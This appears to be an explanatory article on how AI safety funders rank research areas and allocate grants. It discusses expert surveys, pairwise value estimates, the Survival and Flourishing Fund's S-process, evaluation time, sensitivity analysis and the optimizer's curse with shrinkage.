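| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online hub for AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 | About 4 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 | About 21 |
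| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 | About 260 |
| Confidential computing, which protects data and weights while in use | 42.73 | 0.02 | About 2,000 |

The resource hub ranked first of all 68 projects for cost-effectiveness, although workshop participants rated it less than a fifth as important as the deterrence strategy. Gekker and colleagues say two projects were in the top ten for both cost-effectiveness and importance, but their scores place one of these eleventh for importance. Among the 20 projects whose scores they publish, importance varies by a factor of about five and the penalty for effort and crowding by a factor of several hundred, so the cost-effectiveness ranking mostly reflects the penalty.

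The importance ranking has the same small-sample problem as the 2025 survey. Participants rated projects from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the wording of the instructions. A project's score therefore depends mainly on how many people gave it a 5. The deterrence strategy came first, and its converted ratings had a standard deviation of 47.6 points. With at most 14 raters, the standard error of its score is at least 12.7 points, which is more than the 11.7-point gap between first and tenth place. If one participant had given the tenth project a 5 instead of a 4, it would have ranked fifth or higher.

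In a much larger study the same year, *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk rather than research areas. For 18 of these risks, they put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% if current practices continued. Such estimates could help with the importance score, but research may be able to do little to prevent a likely danger.

### Comparing works and grants by ratio

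A rating of 4 or 5 doesn't show how much better one project is than another. In 2022 Nuño Sempere, of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, tried asking for the size of the difference directly. *A peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics* traces such ratio comparisons back to Thurstone in 1927.

*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) describes how six researchers from the effective altruism movement each spent an hour or two comparing 15 works, ranging from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. They used an app that showed them two works at a time, and estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other.

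To turn the answers into a scale, Sempere fixed one work's value at 1 and followed chains of comparisons from it to each of the others. Suppose someone says A is worth 10 times as much as B, B 10 times as much as C, and A 20 times as much as C. If C is worth 1, A is worth 100 by way of B but 20 by direct comparison. Sempere's method takes the geometric mean of the two, √(100 × 20), or about 45. The geometric mean gives an answer ten times too high the same weight as one ten times too low.

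Ryan Carey, commenting on the experiment, suggested finding the values that best fit all the answers at once. If vᵢ is the logarithm of item i's value and rᵢⱼ is the stated ratio between items i and j, this means choosing values to minimise:

Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ − log rᵢⱼ)²

For the three answers above, this method gives A a value of about 34 instead of 45. If the answers were perfectly consistent, both methods would give the same value and the sum would be zero. Later that year, Moss discussed the statistics of such experiments in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (2022).

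The answers were very inconsistent. One participant's successive comparisons implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but he put the ratio at 33 when he compared the two directly. For another pair of works, the ratio was 10 or 50,000, depending on which comparisons Sempere used.

Participants mostly agreed on the order of the works but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable one was than another. One participant rated the most valuable work about 10^5.1 times as valuable as the least. Another, Gavin Leech, put the ratio at about 10^12.6, which is around 30 million times larger. Leech defended an 11-order-of-magnitude gap between a short wiki entry and the book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that the entry had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue more than 1,000 times less important, and made 1,000 times fewer new points. These ratios matter to a funder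 at least as much as the order, since they determine whether the second-best project should get nearly as much money as the best or almost none.

In a second experiment, described in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers estimated how much difference nine real grants had made. This time they gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true ratio. Most of them used both the app and a tree, in which they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, and each reference grant with a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In many cases, one person's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap.

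The researchers then saw their two sets of results together, settled on a best guess and met to discuss the grants. Many attributed most of the total value to a single grant. Before the meeting, for example, one researcher attributed 71% of the value to a grant for research on AI politics at Oxford, 3.3 times the share of the next best grant.

After the discussion, the estimates were much closer. All six ranges for the Oxford grant included the values between 48 and 54, on a scale where the nine grants shared roughly 100 points. One of those ranges ran from 0.1 to 1,000, which makes the overlap weaker evidence of agreement. Sempere saw the convergence as a weak sign of accuracy, since participants could have been sharing what they knew or giving in to social pressure. He suggested testing this with a group that had not heard the discussion.

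Sempere had hoped that a trusted group's combined estimates could become a standard unit of research value, and that forecasters could use it to predict how the group would value new projects. The first experiment made him doubt that the combined estimates were good enough. After the second, he favoured ratios mainly for quick, lower-level decisions. For important decisions, he recommended modelling the path from a grant to its effects. In November 2023, a reader found that the link to the app no longer worked.

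### From a ranking to the next dollar

An area can rank highly and still be a poor place for more money if other funders have already paid for its best projects. The 2025 survey partly accounts for this, because its tractability statement is about an additional $10 million. A well-informed respondent would consider how much funding the area already receives, but respondents may not know the amount. "Significant, measurable" progress could also mean very different amounts of progress in different areas.

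If returns are logarithmic, an extra $10 million does about seven times as much good in an area that has already received $10 million as in an otherwise similar one that has received $100 million. An expert asked whether the money would bring significant progress could reasonably answer "strongly agree" for both. To compare the two areas, a funder would also need to know current spending and estimate how much of each problem the extra money would solve.

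O'Brien and colleagues go further than their data when they call tests of dangerous abilities underfunded relative to their importance, because they didn't collect spending figures for each area. Their evidence is that five of the 31 respondents who favoured such work named a lack of funding for talented people as the main bottleneck. Funding was also changing as they wrote. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had asked for proposals in 21 areas and wanted to spend $40 million across them. One of those areas, testing whether models can hide dangerous behaviour, covers much the same work as the survey's sixth-ranked area.

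Better spending data would help, but it is hard to find. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) worked with a French AI safety centre to consult researchers and funders across ten countries, and describes current investments as made in a "fog".

Experts may also favour their own work. O'Brien and colleagues recruited people who had written typical papers in each area and encouraged them all to rate the areas they knew best. They hoped this would spread any bias evenly, but they couldn't check because the survey was anonymous. The results suggest that any bias was uneven, since the three people who rated the importance of studying overparameterisation, or why very large networks learn so well, gave it an average of only 2. In the first ratio experiment, Linch Zhang valued one of his own posts much more highly than other participants did, but was among the harsher judges of another.

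Financial interests can have a similar effect. Irregular sells security audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Its staff helped design the 2026 study, in which audit protocols and red-teaming specifications had the second and third highest cost-effectiveness scores. Gekker and colleagues disclose this and say that RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias in the method. These steps make deliberate favouritism less likely, but reviewers can't easily tell whether different organisers would have started with a different list of projects.

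Experts' ratings can agree closely and still be wrong if the whole field shares a mistaken assumption. Ruby (2024), in *How do we know that "good research" is good?*, argues that researchers trying to align superintelligent AI can't yet judge their work by whether it succeeds, so they have to rely on the opinions of other researchers whom the field already considers good.

Finally, rankings go out of date quickly. O'Brien and colleagues warned in May 2025, two months after their survey received its last response, that models which reason at length before answering had already created new safety problems. Respondents had also suggested 16 research directions that weren't on the list. O'Brien and colleagues proposed a continuously updated survey, which would keep the ratings current but wouldn't raise the response rate.

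### The case for publishing rough rankings

Supporters don't claim that these exercises are precise. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat their survey as one piece of evidence among many. They mainly argue that funders have to choose anyway, and that without a ranking they may back the most visible laboratories and the most fashionable ideas. The usual alternative is a grantmaker's intuition, which outsiders can't examine. Sempere suspects that funders are about as inconsistent as his participants, who might never have discovered how much they disagreed without writing down their estimates.

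Publishing the numbers does let other people correct mistakes, which they can't do if a grantmaker privately thinks a group is "very promising". To show how a more explicit method might work, Sempere estimated the effect of the Oxford group behind the grant that several participants favoured. He assumed a 12% chance that human-level AI would arrive before 2030, a 30% chance that this would happen in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would then build it. He also assumed that the group's work raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. He concluded that it reduced existential risk by 0.081 percentage points. But multiplying 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 gives 0.162 percentage points. He appears to have multiplied by the initial 50% as well, which halved the result.

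Collecting estimates also takes fairly little time. Sempere estimated that his grant experiment took 2.6 to 4.9 hours of work per grant. He guessed that the effective altruism movement makes 300 to 1,000 grants a year, and calculated that evaluating all of them at that rate would take between 0.5 and 2 full-time evaluators.

This is a good argument for publishing ratings, but a weaker one for following them closely. A funder that supports no work on monitoring AI agents could reasonably use the 2025 survey to question that choice, or to look into an area where experts strongly disagree. It would have little reason to move money from the sixth-ranked area to the third. Funders would learn more if surveys published each person's ratings anonymously, alongside the averages. Readers could then check whether people who rated the same two areas preferred the same one, and whether leaving out any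 single respondent changes the ranking.

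## Turning estimates into a grant budget

A ranking of projects doesn't show how much to give each one. To set a budget, a funder also needs to know how quickly each project would run out of good uses for money and whose judgement to follow when evaluators disagree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund handles both with an unusually explicit procedure called the S-process.

### How the S-process works

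The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes grant recommendations through its "S-process", short for "simulation process". Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to *SFF's “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. In each round, evaluators called recommenders read the applications. For every applicant, each recommender enters a curve showing how much good another dollar would do, depending on how much the applicant has already received. In the 2021 round, recommenders set three numbers for each curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the bend of the curve in between.

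Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to spend their budgets, each giving the next small sum to the applicant with the highest remaining value on their own curve. Every grant moves the applicant further along everyone's curves, so recommenders have less reason to fund a project that others have already funded. The recommenders review the simulated result, discuss their disagreements over several meetings and revise their curves. Tallinn enters similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values another dollar directed by each of them. In 2025 he could also adjust the final amounts.

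Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $300,000 to allocate in steps of $100,000. The table shows how much each of them values giving each applicant a first, second and third $100,000.

| Applicant | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability lab | 100, 90, 80 | 50, 40, 30 | 75, 65, 55 |
| Testing group | 75, 65, 55 | 70, 60, 50 | 72.5, 62.5, 52.5 |
| Theory project | 0, 0, 0 | 90, 65, 40 | 45, 32.5, 20 |

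Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the lab. Ben gives $100,000 to the theory project. Ana then gives the lab a second $100,000, which she values at 90. Ben gives his next $100,000 to the testing group, which he values at 70, compared with 65 for more theory. In the last round, Ana funds the lab again and Ben funds theory, because he values a second $100,000 for the testing group at only 60. The lab ends up with $300,000, the theory project with $200,000 and the testing group with $100,000.

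If the recommenders had spent the same $600,000 according to their average scores, the lab and the testing group would have received $300,000 each, and the theory project would have received nothing. Ana thinks the theory project is worthless, but she can't veto it. Even if Tallinn moved $200,000 from Ben's budget to hers, Ben would spend his remaining $100,000 on the theory project.

### Strong support and average support

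The fund wants this result. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the system favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone likes. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant without stopping it. At least two disowned the grant to the company Ovelle Bio, which still received a $667,000 recommendation.

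The average also has some influence, through a simulated participant called the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which uses the average of everyone's curves. It directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025. FAR AI, a research non-profit, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from this simulated recommender. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety non-profit, got $1.56 million from the three recommenders on one track, $46,000 from the six on another and nothing from the simulated one. That doesn't prove the simulated recommender would have rejected the institute, because its supporters may already have given it all the money that the average curve could justify.

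Following the most enthusiastic recommender means acting on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high. If 12 recommenders make independent errors of the same typical size, the highest estimate will be too high by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. The budgets limit the harm, since Ben has to give up other projects to fund the one he is enthusiastic about. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) describes its approach as "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures in exchange for a few large successes. This is reasonable if project values are as heavy-tailed as many people in the field believe, because averaging the recommenders' estimates would screen out some of the rare projects that matter most.

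Taking turns also avoids a problem with expert surveys, where one person's 4 may be another's 5. The software compares Ben's scores only with his other scores, so it doesn't matter if he is more generous than Ana. An average does need a common scale, and the fund weights the curves to give each recommender equal influence.

### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

The 2025 round had a main track with six recommenders and two specialised tracks with three each, one on using AI to strengthen freedom and avoid concentrations of authority and the other on fairness to disempowered groups. The fund expected the freedom recommenders to direct $2–4 million, but they directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the main track's $14.97 million. Recommenders could fund applications from any track, so applications flagged only for freedom received $1.11 million from the whole round. Tallinn's choice of which recommenders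 to trust probably shaped the budget more than the division into tracks did.

Applicants in 2025 could also ask for some of their money as a matching pledge, paid only if other donors gave too. The software raised these applicants' scores to reflect the outside money. FAR AI chose a rate of $0.25 for each outside dollar, so it had to raise almost $2.9 million to collect its full pledge of $719,000. The higher score makes sense only if the outside donors would otherwise have funded something less useful.

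For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the three tracks and planned $10–20 million for the main one and $2–4 million for each of the others. Climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement have separate rounds with their own recommenders, so nobody compares the return on the last dollar for climate with the return on the last dollar for AI safety, as the equal-marginal-return rule would require.

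An applicant first needs a Speculation Grant to be sure of consideration. This is a quick grant made by a person whom Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers has chosen. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. The fund subtracts this grant from the amount it later recommends, but if the early grant was larger, the group keeps the difference. In 2025, for example, the Center for AI Safety had already received $433,911 when the recommenders settled on $289,000.

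Funders also need a way to split the cost of shared projects. A commenter on *when you donate can matter more than where* recalls that some of the fund's recommenders were less willing to support a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to pay for it. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) introduced a version of the S-process in which multiple funders divide a shared project's cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose a funder with $1 million wants to give a project up to $100,000, and one with $3 million wants to give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 into $25,000 and $75,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

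### A funding bar applied grant by grant

A funder can instead judge proposals one at a time and approve any that meets its funding bar. With a bar of 60 points per $100,000 and the average scores above, the lab and the testing group would get $200,000 each, the theory project would get nothing, and the funder would keep the other $200,000. Applicants get answers much faster this way, and at any time of year, whereas an S-process round takes six to eight months.

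The disadvantage is that the decision can depend on who investigates the proposal. If Ben handled the theory project alone and applied the same bar, he would give it $200,000, while Ana would reject it. They would also need to mean the same thing by 60 points, which is hard when each has seen different proposals.

The S-process can include a bar as well. In 2021, recommenders could allocate money to an imaginary applicant called "hold", which kept it for later rounds. How much the bar matters depends on the supply of good proposals. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and a recommender in several rounds, recalls in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) that he struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but that there were plenty by 2024. The order of projects above the bar hardly matters when there is enough money to fund them all, but it determines which ones get nothing when good projects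 outnumber the available grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also published a simulation of where more money would have gone in 2025. An extra $5 million would have included $780,000 for the biosecurity group SecureBio and $220,000 for METR. With an extra $15 million, METR's share would have risen to $1.21 million and SecureBio's only to $950,000. The better use of the next dollar therefore changed as the budget grew. Part of this reversal may be because the fund changed how it divided money between recommenders after the first $5 million.

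### Calls for proposals

All these methods are for choosing among proposals that have already arrived, but one Coefficient Giving grantmaker says that most of the work is eliciting better ones. Spending a week helping an applicant turn a 50-point plan into an 80-point plan adds more than spending it finding out whether a 70-point plan is really worth 72. A ranking of existing applications leaves out the option of improving them. It also leaves out organisations that don't exist yet, such as the one Coefficient helped two departing laboratory researchers start.

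A call for proposals lets a funder influence many applicants at once. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. It lists the kinds of project the foundation wants to fund, such as helping those countries gain leverage or helping the great powers coordinate, and the kinds it won't. The foundation expected most grants to be between $100,000 and $2 million. The first application form should take less than an hour, and the foundation promised a final decision within eight weeks.

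Grants from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients may also get computing resources and expert guidance, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The project invites work from fields such as economics, game theory and cryptography, whose researchers might not otherwise think of applying to an AI safety funder.

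The funder has to choose the topic of a call for proposals before seeing any applications, so a mistake in ranking research areas carries over into the call. Some researchers will redescribe existing work to fit the topic, and others with better ideas outside it won't apply. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is more open because it doesn't target a particular type of organisation, but it doesn't advise applicants individually on what to propose.

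### Little time and few written standards

*Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the fund's 2026 round had over 200 applications even after an initial filter. Each recommender was expected to spend 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application, including meetings. If all 12 recommenders on the three tracks worked the expected hours, each application would get about 1.8 hours in total, compared with at least 2.6 hours per grant in Sempere's experiment. Mowshowitz regularly worked longer, sometimes several times longer, and still felt short of time. He writes that the process "was clearly breaking down" under the volume of applications.

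He is still positive about it. Better software, including AI tools, helped in 2026, and he expects further gains. The S-process also doesn't need every recommender to study every project. One strong supporter is enough, and the rules only require recommenders to skim each eligible application. But a project's potential supporter has to notice it while skimming, which is less likely when an unfamiliar group proposes an unusual plan. *Lightcone Commons* goes further and lets evaluators ignore whole areas. They can then read fewer proposals and study each one properly, but a proposal outside everyone's interests may get no reader.

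Another criticism is that major funders lack written scoring rubrics. Without a rubric, applicants can't tell which weakness led to their rejection, and two grantmakers may reject similar projects for opposite reasons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires its recommenders to express their judgments as numbers, but it gives unsuccessful applicants no feedback. The main argument against rubrics is that applicants learn to tailor their proposals to them. Mowshowitz worries that new philanthropists will put too much money into safe choices that are easy to explain, and a rubric could make this worse. A funder could avoid much of that risk by writing down its reasons after each decision instead of publishing a points system in advance.

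Written reasons would also help funders learn from their mistakes if someone later checked the results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it generally doesn't track what grantees do after a grant, so Tallinn has to decide which recommenders deserve larger budgets without systematic evidence from the fund about whose past choices worked.

### When evaluation time is the scarce resource

Where grantmakers' time runs out before the money does, as Luke Muehlhauser describes at Coefficient, ranking proposals by return per dollar is a mistake. The funder should rank them by how much good an hour of evaluation is expected to do:

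gain per hour = p × (r − λ) × g ÷ h

Here p is the chance that the proposal clears the bar, r is its return per dollar if it does, λ is the bar, g is the grant size and h is the hours needed to evaluate it. The formula subtracts λ because the funder could spend the same money on another project at the bar.

In the following example, the bar is 10 units of benefit per $1 million, and all three proposals will clear it once someone has evaluated them.

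| Proposal | Grant | Return per $1 million | Hours needed | Gain over the bar | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New research group | $200,000 | 40 | 40 | 6 | 0.15 |
| Large research programme | $5 million | 16 | 60 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Renewal for a known group | $1 million | 14 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |

Ranking the grants by return per dollar reverses the order given by gain per hour. A grantmaker with 64 hours who followed the return-per-dollar ranking would evaluate the new group, have too little time left for the large programme, and finish with the renewal, for a total gain of 10 units. If the same grantmaker followed the gain-per-hour ranking, they would fund the renewal and the large programme, for a gain of 34 units.

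The same reasoning shows how much higher the bar should be for proposals that are slow to vet. If another hour of evaluation is worth μ units, a proposal certain to pass needs a return of at least:

λ + μ × h ÷ g

With μ at 0.2, the large programme needs a return of 12.4 units per $1 million and the renewal needs 10.8. The new group needs 50 but returns only 40, so the funder should turn it away even though its return is the highest of the three. If money became scarce instead, μ would fall towards zero, λ would rise, and the funder would again rank grants by return per dollar.

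Funders who follow this reasoning will favour large grants. Stan reports that Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 12 recommenders allocated to dozens of groups in 2025. Yet Habryka argues that many of the most effective grants are small. The 40 hours spent on a new group would also make that group's next application, which may be larger, quicker to judge, so a funder that considers only the current grant will keep renewing grants to groups it already knows.

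It may be better to buy more evaluation. In the example, an hour worth 0.2 units matches $20,000 of grants at the bar, far more than a grantmaker's hourly wage. *Lightcone Commons* pays evaluators 2% of the money they direct. Habryka suggests that a funder allow about ten hours to choose evaluators to trust, compared with 50 to choose projects directly. The fee makes evaluation easier to expand, but it doesn't depend on how much work the evaluation takes. An evaluator directing $1 million earns $20,000 whether the money goes to one familiar organisation or to 20 new ones that each need careful study.

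## How far rankings move when assumptions change

Rankings and grant budgets both depend on estimated returns, and many inputs to those estimates are guesses. A funder can find out which guesses matter with sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and seeing whether the ranking or the budget changes.

### Changing one input, then all of them

Suppose a funder is comparing two projects. A testing project takes two years and removes ten millionths of the risk of catastrophe per $1 million, provided it finishes before dangerous AI arrives. A theory project removes thirty millionths on the same condition, but takes eight years. For each project:

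return = probability of catastrophe × share of risk removed × chance of finishing in time

The funder's baseline is a 10% probability of catastrophe and even odds that dangerous AI arrives within ten years. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, a project that takes t years has a 2^(−t/10) chance of finishing before dangerous AI arrives. The table gives returns in microdooms per $1 million, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of catastrophe. Each row changes only one input from the baseline.

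| Change from the baseline | Testing | Theory | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 1.72 | Theory |
| Probability of catastrophe is 1% | 0.09 | 0.17 | Theory |
| Probability of catastrophe is 50% | 4.35 | 8.61 | Theory |
| Even odds of dangerous AI within 20 years | 0.93 | 2.27 | Theory |
| Even odds of dangerous AI within 3 years | 0.63 | 0.47 | Testing |
| Theory removes only ten millionths of the risk | 0.87 | 0.57 | Testing |

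It also helps to calculate the values at which the ranking changes. Testing ranks above theory if the median arrival time is under 3.8 years, or if theory removes less than about 15 millionths of the risk, which is half the original estimate. The funder can then judge whether either condition is plausible, which is easier than defending an exact forecast.

Changing one input at a time can miss combinations that change the ranking. Theory still ranks first if the median arrival time is five years, and also if theory removes 20 millionths of the risk instead of 30. If both are true, testing ranks first, by 0.76 to 0.66.

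A Monte Carlo simulation measures how often the ranking changes by drawing every input at random, recalculating the ranking and repeating this thousands of times. Suppose the median arrival time is equally likely to be 3, 5, 10 or 20 years, and the share of risk each project removes has about a two-thirds chance of being between half and twice its estimate. Theory then comes first in about 64% of draws. If a funder publishes only the ranking, readers won't see that another project comes first in the other 36%.

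Each draw has to use the same arrival date for both projects because they will face the same future. Separate dates would produce ranking reversals that could never happen. The 64% also doesn't measure how far apart the two projects' returns are in each draw. A project that usually wins by a little can have a lower expected return than one that occasionally wins by a lot, so a funder needs the expected returns as well as the 64%.

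### Inputs that every option shares

Raising the probability of catastrophe from 1% to 50% makes both projects 50 times as valuable and leaves their order unchanged. The reason is clear from the ratio of their returns, where M is the median number of years until dangerous AI arrives:

theory ÷ testing = (30 × 2^(−8/M)) ÷ (10 × 2^(−2/M)) = 3 × 2^(−6/M)

The probability of catastrophe cancels when comparing two projects that reduce the same risk, but M doesn't, because a short timeline hurts the slow project more than the fast one. People can therefore disagree widely about the danger of AI and still agree on which safety project to fund. Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive can change their choice, even if they agree about the danger. Hazem's error over the Samotsvety forecast made an estimate 33 times too small, but it would not have changed the order of any two such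 projects.

The same thing happens in a more elaborate model from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which compares taking extra safety compute from a laboratory's customers with taking it from capability research. Lowering the probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25% reduces the benefit of one safety plan from 24 percentage points to 11, but doesn't change the point at which one source of compute becomes cheaper than the other.

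An input is shared only if it affects the value of every option in the same proportion. If a funder raises its estimate of AI catastrophe because it is more worried about engineered pandemics, testing models for biological-weapons risks becomes more valuable, but research on deceptive models doesn't. The probability of AI catastrophe also matters when a funder compares AI safety with options outside AI, such as malaria nets. If the funder has a fixed bar for funding, a higher probability can allow more projects to meet it without changing their order.

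### The optimizer's curse

Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one will probably be too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper in *Management Science*. Suppose a funder estimates the values of several areas, and write μ for an area's true value and V for its estimate. Let c be the area with the highest estimate, which the funder chooses, and b the area that is really best. Then:

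V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first inequality holds because b's true value is at least as high as c's, and the second because c's estimate is at least as high as b's. If the estimates are unbiased, the last term averages zero, so the first term, the overestimate of the chosen area, averages zero or more. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof and reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for the size of the effect. When all the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten.

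If ten research areas all have a true value of 1, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest will therefore average:

1 + 1.54 × 0.5 = 1.77

The funder expects 77% more than it will get. This overestimate does no harm when the funder chooses among the ten areas, since they are all equally good, but it does when the funder compares the chosen area with something else. A funder with a bar of 1.5 would usually approve the area with the highest estimate even though none of the ten meets that bar. The overestimate grows with the number of areas. Among 76, the number O'Brien and colleagues ranked, the highest estimate would be about 2.4 standard deviations too high if all the areas were equally promising.

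The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's paper also simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, but their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reported that a simulation error had made the effect look too small. All values below except the percentages are in standard deviations of the estimation error.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Overestimate, as first published | Overestimate, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
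|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The highest estimate in a ranking tends to be too high, but this bias is weaker when the estimates share errors. Suppose two projects are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate will be too high 75% of the time. If both errors come from the same wrong input, both estimates will be too high half the time and too low half the time, so the top estimate is right on average.

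The curse can also affect the choice of AI safety as a cause. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* applies it to rankings of threats to humanity, where evidence is thin and experts disagree by orders of magnitude. A funder that picked AI because it had the highest estimated risk may be overestimating that risk. It could then spend too much on AI safety overall, but the error wouldn't favour one safety project over another.

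### Shrinking uncertain estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as one piece of evidence and combine it with a prior, a probability distribution for the area's value before anyone evaluated it. If both the prior and the errors are normally distributed, the adjusted estimate is:

adjusted estimate = m + w × (V − m), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Here m is the prior mean, τ is the prior standard deviation and σ is the standard deviation of the error. The weight w is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very rough one. Statisticians call the adjustment shrinkage because it pulls estimates towards the prior mean.

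With a prior mean of 1 and a prior standard deviation of 1, the adjustment reverses this ranking:

| | Estimate | Error | Weight | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 3 | 2 | 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2 | 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4 |
| Area B | 2 | 0.5 | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 |

If the two estimates had been equally reliable, both would have shrunk by the same proportion and A would have stayed first. The correction can change the ranking only when reliability or the prior differs between options. This is common when a funder compares a new theory of alignment with a training programme whose costs are known.

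In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 15 well-studied charity projects and 15 speculative ones. All 30 drew their true effects from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives, but the errors in their estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the well-studied projects and 200 for the speculative ones. In 10,000 runs, a speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time, but it was usually the wrong choice. On these assumptions, the top speculative project has an estimate of about 390 lives on average and saves about 78, while the top well-studied project has an estimate of about 190 and saves about 155. With shrinkage, titotal's simulated funder chose the well-studied project 90% of the time and was right 75% of the time.

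This doesn't show that funders should avoid speculative research, because titotal gave both groups the same distribution of true effects. If the true values of speculative projects are also four times as spread out, the weights are equal and the order stays the same. A very high estimate is also more likely to be genuine if project values are heavy-tailed.

### The prior is also a guess

Holden Karnofsky made a broader version of this argument in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He was replying to people who multiplied rough guesses together and gave to whatever scored highest. Some of them held that extinction is so bad that any imaginable chance of preventing it must beat other causes. He objected that the method gives no credit for good evidence. Under it, a restaurant with three five-star reviews would outrank one with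 200 reviews averaging 4.75, and charities would do better by making large claims than by publishing results that might disprove them.

Karnofsky applied the shrinkage formula, whose mathematics Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote up for him, to extravagant claims. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X with an error that is also about X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). When the error grows with the claim in this way, bigger claims count for less, so a claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01.

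Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of Giving What We Can, agreed that funders should adjust their estimates but objected to using a normal prior in such cases. A normal distribution treats extreme values as almost impossible, so funders who use one will dismiss huge claims almost automatically. A heavier-tailed prior would discount those claims less. The disagreement matters a great deal for AI safety because almost every estimate of return in the field is rough and large.

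Karnofsky admitted that a prior is hard to justify. The beer-rating website BeerAdvocate, for example, adds ten imaginary average reviews to each beer's real ones, but gave no reason for choosing ten rather than one or 100. Karnofsky recalled that when the site switched from a larger number, lesser-known beers overtook famous ones. For a charity, there is no obvious average to use. A prior for interpretability research could be based on other interpretability grants, all AI safety research, or all scientific research.

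The choice of prior can decide the ranking. In the table above, Area A regains first place if the prior standard deviation is more than 1.87 instead of 1, or if the prior mean is more than 1.67. David Barry, commenting on Karnofsky's essay, started from an estimate of $100 per life saved, which he took to be in the top 5% of charities. He calculated a prior of $260 per life if the middle 95% of charities spanned a factor of ten in cost-effectiveness, and $4,500 if they spanned a factor of 10,000.

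A funder can try to estimate the prior from the options themselves, using hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Andrew Gelman, a statistician, recalls in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one he published a year later both used this method. If a funder's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the errors in them have a standard deviation of 0.5, the true values have a standard deviation of about √(0.6² − 0.5²) = 0.33, so each estimate should get a weight of only 0.31. But the funder still has to know the size of the errors, which normally means comparing past predictions with results, and AI safety funders have few results.

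A former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell makes this objection in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). The author says the data for a well-grounded prior rarely exist, and that using intuition instead makes a hunch look mathematical. To illustrate, the author puts the chance of simulating a whole human brain at 1 in 10,000, reconsiders and says 1 in 100, then compromises on 1 in 1,000. The essay recommends favouring options that look good under several different models. Karnofsky also gave more weight to conclusions that unrelated lines of evidence supported.

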